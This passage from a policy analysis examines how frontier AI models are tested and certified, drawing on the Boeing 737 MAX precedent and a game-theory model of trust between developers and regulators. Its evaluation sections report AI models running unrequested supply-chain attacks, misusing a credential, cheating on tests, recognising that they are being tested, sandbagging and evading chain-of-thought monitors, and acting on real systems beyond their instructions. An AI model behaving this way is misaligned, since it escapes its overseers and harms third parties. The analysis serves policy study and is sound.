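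Other cases have probably never been tied to a developer. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Wang and Soni also mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. A government in either position depends on the developer to say whether the developer's software was responsible.

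Developers can fairly say that these incidents came from mistakes, not lies. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet during the test. But a company that wrongly believes its test environment is sealed will sincerely certify that it is. Better incentives would give the company more reason to check, but someone would still have to do the checking. The disclosures also count somewhat in the developers' favour, since Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. However, it declined to name the three organisations, so outsiders could not compare its account with theirs.

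### Models that developers held back

In 2026, developers several times delayed models that they could have released profitably, so they did not always follow the calculation in the invented example.

Of the developers making these decisions, Anthropic gave up the most when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still benefited, because selected partners used the model during that time and the announcement brought the company a great deal of attention. Withholding the model also didn't fully contain it, since an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to the same post.

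OpenAI paused part of its training for about two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. In September it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes to poor results in safety evaluations. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is perhaps the best evidence for self-certification, because the company's executives acted on a bad result from its own tests even though the product was finished. The interruption was fairly short, and OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The successor may have fixed the problem, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it, and customers must rely mainly on the company to tell them which.

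Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, applies to training, not to a finished model. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company has also begun training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue.

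Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that the delay achieves much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the research behind them continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He sees more value in another of Anthropic's steps, a rule against using a new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training it. He estimates that following this rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Olle Häggström finds even this offer hopelessly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow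 once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

These estimates measure how much time a pause gains, not whether Anthropic has been honest about it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue. Tech Trenches nevertheless accepts that the company probably moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month. The filing gives outsiders better evidence than the essay, since a false statement in the filing could cost Anthropic money.

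OpenAI's August pause shows how hard it is to follow a developer's claims. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned training run, which it had put on hold, on 28 August. More than two weeks later, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described that run as reportedly on hold. The newspaper was following the story closely but could not tell whether the pause had ended, even though OpenAI had not misled anyone.

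Anthropic's share price does not show whether its delay was costly. The shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Investors may have seen caution as good for business, but Tech Trenches points out that a major index added the company at that day's close, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing.

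Developers also announce the models they delay, but nobody publishes a list of the models they released despite doubts. The several real delays on record therefore can't show how often a developer's caution outweighs its commercial interest.

### Whether restraint by some companies binds the others

Amodei thinks good behaviour spreads between companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In the second part of his essay, he writes that this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect. He calls this a race to the top. The pledges on embedded evaluators are a good example, because Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic's.

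Evaluators are fairly easy to copy, however. Delay is a much bigger sacrifice, and Anthropic has been reluctant to commit to it alone. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing progress would require coordination across the industry. Thezvi reads Anthropic's October filing the same way.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor has an equally dangerous model ready and intends to release it next week. If the first developer waits two months, it gives up its $500 million, and the public still faces nearly the same risk from the competitor's model. If the competitor is six months behind, the same wait protects the public for the whole two months. Voluntary restraint therefore works best for a company with a clear lead, which fits the case of Mythos and helps explain why Anthropic made its pause pledge depend on having such a lead.

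Diario TI reports that Amodei presents his company's recent steps as experiments, not as permanent commitments. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses on 30 November when they asked for stricter rules. So the companies with the best evidence for self-certification used it to argue for something stronger. Their argument holds whatever their motives, because a pause by Anthropic does not stop a less careful developer that is only slightly behind.

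### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator lets a company certify part of its own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on people outside the agency for decades because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA when they confirm that a design meets the rules. The FAA decides how much work to hand over, and for the 737 MAX it eventually handed over most of it, including the safety assessment for new flight-control software called MCAS.

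MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically if a single sensor showed that it was too high. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could act at low speeds. The FAA group that decides how much training pilots need did not learn about the change in time. Boeing asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed based on what it had been told about the earlier, weaker version.

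The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, from September 2020, describes other information that Boeing did not pass on to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

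Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States. The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion by most estimates, far more than it could have saved on training. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the failure, presumably because the people making each decision did not expect a crash.

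In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress left routine work with manufacturers' engineers but gave the FAA more control over judgments about new features. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the manufacturer's individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

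The precedent is weaker evidence against self-certification than it may seem. American airlines had an excellent safety record during the decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work, and aircraft without a new system like MCAS went through the same process without disaster. But Boeing was certifying its aircraft against published rules, on behalf of an agency that could refuse approval or take the work back. Under the September accord, a frontier developer judges its model against its own standard, and nobody has to approve the result. Frontier models also tend to gain abilities that their developers did not plan, so more of the work is like assessing MCAS than like routinely checking seats or wiring.

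The FAA's later dealings with Boeing show that a regulator can withdraw a company's authority to certify its own products and later restore part of it. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors issue it instead. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, a manufacturing failure that the reform of the design process had not prevented. The FAA let Boeing resume issuing some certificates in September 2025, and the company and the agency's inspectors now issue them in alternate weeks.

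## Can anyone outside the company judge a model in time?

The FAA could take certificates back from Boeing because it had its own inspectors who knew how to examine an aircraft. Approval and outside audits of frontier models need similarly skilled people, who must also reach a conclusion in time to affect the release. Several organisations now do this work, and some have found flaws that developers then fixed. But their results depend heavily on how they set up the tests, and are becoming harder to interpret with newer models.

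### What a pre-release evaluation consists of

Before an evaluation, the developer and the tester agree on which version of the model the tester will use, for how long, and whether the tester may read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, says developers often hand over models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A tester needs such a version because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The tester also needs the version customers will get, to see how much of that ability the safeguards block.

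Capability tests measure what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, which makes success easy to check. AISI also builds larger simulations, including The Last Ones, which imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

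The tester has to decide how long the model may keep trying. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes the model's measured ability, and even how fast frontier models seem to be improving. A low limit makes testing cheaper but may lead the tester to underestimate what a patient attacker could get from the same model.

Other tests check whether a model breaks rules without being asked to. The tester gives an agent a legitimate task, leaves open a way to complete it by breaking the rules, and records whether the agent does so.

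Testers then try to defeat the safeguards on the customers' version. They may reword a forbidden request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or use software to generate attacks. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When an attack works, the developer can fix the weakness before launch. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). A careful tester repeats the attack after the patch, because a fix for one wording may not block others.

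The testers report what they tried, how often it worked and what risks remain. The developer needs the details, while the public may get a summary or nothing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released. Such findings can determine whether a model may be released only if somebody has already decided how much risk is too much.

### Who can do the work

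CAISI's agreements with AI developers should give it good access to their models. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. But participation is voluntary, so a developer can withdraw.

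The centre has little money for its role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton puts it at $15 million. If CAISI examined 20 models a year and did nothing else, $10 million would give it $500,000 per model for salaries, computing and secure facilities.

CAISI also lacks stable leadership. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials pushed him out after four days. A Commerce official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying the department had decided on a different direction while Burns was still completing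 the hiring formalities.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November there was still no permanent director.

The reported stop-work order is harder to assess because the claim comes from Dean Ball's June newsletter essay, which relies on reports he does not name. Ball also writes that CAISI's staff could not communicate with other government agencies. The order cannot have stopped all of CAISI's work throughout the months after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, because CAISI signed the three agreements during that time. Even a partial order would have kept the government's civilian experts out of the discussion when officials most needed them.

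Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials also told CAISI to pause public reports while they put the June order into effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about those reports on 26 June (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

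The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House may give the centre more influence. CNA reports that they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that the centre might get more money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. A developer in a dispute with the White House would instead fear that officials would make the findings harsher.

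The NSA has hacking experience and secret intelligence, but it has not published its tests, so outsiders cannot tell how well it measures models. Biological risks are also well outside its usual work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that the government has lost decades of expertise in cyber threats through staff cuts, and that the June order does not specify how the agencies involved will find people to test models.

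AISI has the strongest public record of the three government bodies. It publishes many of its methods and has tested unreleased American models since 2024, sometimes with CAISI. However, it depends on companies that Britain cannot compel to cooperate. Kelly relayed reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold their new models from AISI. An American approval system that relied on AISI's skill would therefore first need to secure AISI's access to new models.

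### What outside testing has added

The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A blog post by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the totals as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of the 34 cases, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages.

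AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra for a different kind of misbehaviour and got a worse result. It gave the model hacking tasks in simulations, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside its task. Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

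Both findings can be true, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking task where breaking the rules helps it succeed. Someone who knew only OpenAI's average would not have expected the second result. AISI's finding is also limited because customers get Astra with the filters on, and the test does not show how often that version would do the same.

An outside body can also give competing companies' models the same tasks. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. At the time of the June export controls, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could do the work that had alarmed officials about Claude Fable 5. The scores give that claim some independent support, although Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview and the tasks measured skill, not the strength of safeguards.

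AISI's comparisons also help with the dispute over how much a delay would hurt the United States. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A two-month review would use up half of a four-month lead, so the case against long reviews is stronger if the lead is that short than if it is the six to 12 months Amodei describes.

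Private evaluators can also contribute. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. On short network-attack tasks, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 94, a smaller difference because Sol was already close to the maximum. A tester who used only the short tasks would have missed most of the improvement.

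### Where the results mislead

METR, a research group, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. It got three incompatible results for GPT-5.6 Sol and said the figures were not robust. A law that set a threshold on this measure would have to specify how to calculate it. Otherwise, the developer and the regulator could each cite the result that suited them.

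Cheating by models makes test scores harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in all five models it examined. The models took shortcuts or did things the task's rules expressly prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 per cent. Testers who count these runs as successes may credit a model with skills it didn't use, but counting them as failures may underrate a model that would also take shortcuts in a real attack.

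Models may also work out that they are in a test. Researchers at AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this might behave well only because it expects to be checked.

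OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade or reward them. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is sensible, but it also means the company that had studied Astra longest was still revising its account of the tests after customers had the model.

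The danger for an approval system is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could, and so pass a review designed to stop it. One safeguard is to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI reports that this works less well for Astra than for Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks.

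These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they do not show that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But an outside tester with a few weeks of access relies on the same written reasoning to tell whether a model could not do a task or chose to fail it, and usually has fewer other ways to find out than the developer. Testers would be helped by access to the model's internal workings, or by permission to retrain a copy and see whether its scores suddenly rise. Developers will be reluctant to grant either, because both involve their most valuable secrets.

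Testers can miss an important flaw even when they have more time. Claude Fable 5's safeguards had thousands of hours of testing before Amazon's researchers found a way round them.

Outside testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and an OpenAI model took the other two. According to OpenAI, AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible cause. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Any agency that tests models with their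 safeguards removed will need isolation as strict as it would expect of a developer.

### Thirty days in a seven-week lead

A frontier model typically holds first place for about seven weeks on the Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results. The 30-day review in the June order equals about 60 per cent of that time. A developer that waited while its rivals carried on would have only about 19 days in first place.

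A developer loses less by waiting if every other developer has to wait too. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model seven weeks before OpenAI finishes a better one. If each company waits 30 days, Anthropic's model still leads for seven weeks, but the lead starts 30 days later. Customers get both models later and the companies earn revenue later, but neither company gains on the other. A voluntary review therefore hurts developers most when they take part and others don't.

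Testers can save time by preparing the simulations and examining an early version before the developer has finished, leaving only the differences for the end. However, training after the early tests may change the model in a way that nobody rechecks. AISI has also published a tool that saves time by stopping a test once its estimate is stable and continuing where the uncertainty is high. Carvao reports that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has called for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks". Days may be enough for an update to a familiar model, but a new model that can hide what it is doing needs longer, mostly because people have to read what it did and work out why.

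### What a fairly accurate test would get wrong

Even a good test would make many mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers want to release 20 frontier models a year, and two are dangerous. The test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

On average, the test would hold back 1.8 of the two dangerous models each year. It would also hold back 1.8 of the 18 safe ones, so half of all holds would be mistakes. An average of one dangerous model would reach the public every five years, compared with ten if there were no test.

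The table shows what happens if the regulator or the models change.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models held per year | Safe models held per year | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 per cent, wrongly flags 10 per cent | 1.8 | 1.8 | One every 5 years |
| Stricter: catches 99 per cent, wrongly flags 30 per cent | 1.98 | 5.4 | One every 50 years |
| The original test, with an equally accurate second test that can clear a flagged model | 1.62 | 0.18 | One every 2.6 years |
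| The original test, but sandbagging cuts the share caught to 50 per cent | 1.0 | 1.8 | One a year |

A regulator has to choose between these errors. The stricter test makes more sense for downloadable weights, and the second test for paid access, where a developer can still withdraw a model that was wrongly cleared. The figures for the second test assume that errors in the two tests are unrelated, which is optimistic if both teams use similar tasks and the model recognises them.

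Nobody knows the real error rates. If officials approve a dangerous model, they may discover the mistake when it causes harm, but if they hold back a safe one, they never see how it would have performed after release. If half of all holds were mistaken, a flag would justify a closer examination but would be a weak reason for an indefinite ban. Developers would also need a quick way to show that their model had been held by mistake.

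### Secret tests and published thresholds

Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder to game. Published questions may end up in a model's training data, even by accident, raising the model's score without a matching rise in its ability. If the test measures dangerous skills, a developer could train the model to fail those questions while leaving the skills mostly intact.

But a secret test can contain errors that nobody outside will notice. In AISI's incident, a test by one of the most experienced institutes in the field contained an unclear instruction, and OpenAI could comment on it because AISI had explained the set-up. Under the June order's classified benchmark, a company might learn only that its model had crossed the threshold. It could not tell whether the model had the skill or had reached the score through a shortcut, or whether officials had given a competitor's model the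 same test. Even when a test is secret, a model may guess from the style of the tasks that it is being tested.

Officials can publish the threshold while keeping the test questions secret. De Mooy points out in Tech Policy Press that export rules did this for decades, stating the encryption key length or hardware performance that brought a product under control while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The public screen she proposes could not rely on training compute alone, because later fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities without taking a model over the threshold.

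OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a threshold for hacking skill can also be public. The company's Critical level is roughly the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes some of the evidence. The model built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Competitors and legislators can see from this description what kind of result counts, and it doesn't include working code that an attacker could use.

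The tests could stay secret while in use. A reviewer with a security clearance, independent of both the NSA and the developer, could check the scoring and rerun disputed tasks. The developer could receive records of what its model did, with sensitive details removed. Testers could retire some questions every year and publish the harmless ones, as many examination boards do with past papers. To keep the live questions secret, testers would have to run the model on government machines, because a developer that hosts its own model during the test can read every question.

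## How distrust on both sides decides whether an arrangement holds

A developer that lets officials run a secret test on government machines has to trust them with its weights and with whatever the test finds. Officials who promise an answer within 30 days have to trust that the developer has told them what it already knows. Either side could gain by breaking that trust. Whether they cooperate anyway depends on how much they would gain and what they would lose later. A simple model from game theory makes this more precise.

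Suppose one developer deals with one agency. The developer can cooperate by disclosing everything relevant about a new model, including the tests that went badly, or it can disclose only the minimum. The agency can cooperate by keeping to the rules it has announced, or it can use its discretion. If both cooperate, each gets 3, because officials learn of dangers early and the company can plan its launch. If neither does, each gets 1. A side that cooperates alone gets 0, while the side that exploits it gets T, for temptation. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

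| Developer's result, then agency's | Agency keeps to its rules | Agency uses discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses fully | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| Developer discloses the minimum | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

### When both sides would rather cooperate

Suppose first that T is 2, so exploiting the other side is worth less than cooperating with it. Both sides then prefer mutual cooperation, but they may still not reach it. If the developer thinks the agency will keep to its rules with probability p, full disclosure is worth 3p on average, and minimal disclosure is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Full disclosure is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2. The same calculation applies to the agency.

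A developer that puts the chance at 40 per cent expects 1.2 from disclosing fully and 1.4 from holding back, so it holds back. At 60 per cent the figures are 1.8 and 1.6, so it discloses. The technology and the law are the same in both cases. Attitudes alone can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides want. Distrust also tends to confirm itself, because a company that discloses little gives officials a reason to use their discretion.

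If this were the whole problem, it would be fairly easy to solve. A few reviews that ended on time and a few incidents that developers reported promptly might raise both estimates above one half. Regular contact might help too. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) records that in July the White House and three departments launched GOLD EAGLE, a standing, voluntary structure for coordinating with the AI industry.

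### When exploiting the other side pays more

But the temptation may well be larger than 3. A developer that hides a bad test result can sell the model for months before officials find out. An agency that controls a launch can ask for something in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might serve the public at first and restrict speech later.

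Now let T be 4. In a single encounter, cooperating is never the best choice. If the other side cooperates, exploiting it yields 4 instead of 3, and if it doesn't, holding back yields 1 instead of 0. Both sides reason this way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Better attitudes don't help, because a side that is certain the other will act in good faith gains most by exploiting that good faith.

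Cooperation can survive if the two sides expect to meet again. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats, and never again after that. Let w be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. Cheating gains T − 3 once, then costs 2 in every later round, because each side gets 1 instead of 3. Those later losses are worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w). Cheating doesn't pay when

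T − 3 ≤ 2w/(1 − w), which rearranges to w ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

The weight must be at least one third when T = 4, which most companies and agencies could manage, and at least seven ninths (about 0.78) when T = 10. The temptation can differ between the two sides, and cooperation lasts only if each side's weight meets its own minimum.

A technology that people see as decisive makes both parts of the condition harder to meet. It raises the temptation, T, because the side that gets the better of the other gains a lasting advantage. It also shortens the future, because a side that has fallen permanently behind can no longer retaliate. Even a perfectly patient agency facing a temptation of 10 will cheat if it thinks there is more than a 22 per cent chance that this round is the last one that matters. With a temptation of 4, that chance would have to exceed two thirds.

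This calculation depends only on what each side believes, so talk of a decisive lead can undermine cooperation even if no such lead exists. Officials such as Clayton encourage belief in such a lead when they stress the danger of coming second. Developers do the same when they tell investors and legislators that superintelligence is near, and security agencies may well respond by treating the next model as too important to leave to a procedure.

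### What a penalty changes

A penalty can replace trust. If the penalty for cheating is greater than T − 3, a side does worse by cheating a cooperative partner than by cooperating. With T = 10 and a penalty of 8, cheating yields 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating.

The penalty's effect depends on when it applies. If it falls only on a side that cheats an honest partner, the game becomes the first one again, with a temptation of 2, and each side still has to think the other at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If it applies whatever the other side has done, cheating against a partner who also cheats yields 1 − 8 = −7, compared with 0 for cooperating. Each side then does best by cooperating, whatever it expects of the other. For a temptation between 3 and 4, this requires a penalty greater than 1. In practice, a developer should have to report an incident even if officials have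 treated it unfairly, and officials should have to give reasons even to a company that has hidden something.

Penalizing only one side leaves that side worse off. If only the developer faces a penalty, it discloses fully and the agency takes advantage. A company that foresees this will fight the law or put less in writing. Officials would react in much the same way if the law bound only them.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If only half of all cheating is detected, the penalty for a temptation of 10 has to exceed 14. Detection may be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models grow more powerful.

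Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would impose penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system. The hypothetical developer that gained $500 million by releasing a model two months early would pay $120 million for sixty days at the lower rate, which it could treat as a business expense. At the higher rate it would pay $1.2 billion. The bill would therefore deter open defiance much better than concealment, which officials are also more likely to miss.

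### Rivals, foreign states and elections

The model leaves out rival developers, who can make an arrangement less stable or more so. A company with a competitor close behind gains more by cutting corners, so its T rises. But rivals may also restrain the agency. Suppose it exploits one of five developers and all five disclose only the minimum from then on. With T = 10, the agency still gains 7 once, but it loses 10 in every later round instead of 2, and the weight it must give the future falls from 0.78 to 7/17, or about 0.41. Rivals restrain the agency in this way only if the other four learn what happened and see it as a threat to themselves. When officials act through unpublished letters and oral evidence, competitors cannot judge whether the company deserved its treatment, and some may welcome a rival's setback.

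Foreign states can also make cooperation at home harder or easier to sustain. If a careful review lets a foreign competitor catch up, cooperation might be worth 2 to each side instead of 3. With T = 4, the weight needed doubles from one third to two thirds. But a foreign threat also makes a quarrel at home more damaging. If mutual distrust is worth 0 instead of 1, and cooperation is still worth 3, the weight needed falls from one third to a quarter. So the argument about China that officials use against slow reviews is also an argument against disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

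The model's most serious omission is changes of government. It assumes that the same agency returns for every round, but the official who made a promise may be gone before the next AI model is ready. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the administration should act at once through executive measures, but that these are as easy to undo as to make, and only legislation would bind the next administration.

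Honest mistakes also cause trouble. A developer that reports a break-in late may have hidden it or may only just have found it, and officials often can't tell which. If a single misreading ended cooperation for good, no arrangement would last long. A milder response is to withdraw cooperation for a fixed time and then resume. With a weight of 0.9, withdrawing for one round is enough to deter cheating when the temptation, T, is 4, but five rounds are needed when T is 10.

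### What would bind the state

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than keeping it. A state can become stronger by giving up a power. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this happened in England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained control over royal finances and the crown could no longer change the terms of its loans at will. Lenders became more willing to lend, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Later economic historians point out that interest rates stayed high for decades, so lenders may have taken a long time to believe the promise. Developers might likewise tell a security agency more if it gave up some discretion, but probably not in the first year.

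A statute is the firmest way to secure an arrangement. An executive order is weaker because the president who signs it can revoke it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals now before Congress: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before every release of an advanced model.

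The order in which a law's parts take effect can affect trust. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that this delay is too long for safety. It would also expose developers to the emergency power before they could read the standards meant to guide its use.

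A statute that limits the president needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, which is 31 and 11 short of two-thirds of each full chamber. Either Trump would have to see some advantage in binding his own officials, or many Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats.

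Public thresholds let everyone see when officials depart from them. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework behind the June order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Writing in Tech Policy Press, De Mooy proposes that reviewers who fail to report on their work should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, their authority would lapse until Congress renewed it.

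Releasing a model by default when the approval deadline passes removes the easiest way for officials to exploit the process, which is to say nothing while the product loses value. This rule suits paid access, which a company can withdraw. Downloadable weights cannot be recalled, so a missed deadline could instead send the case to a judge within days, and officials would have to explain their delay.

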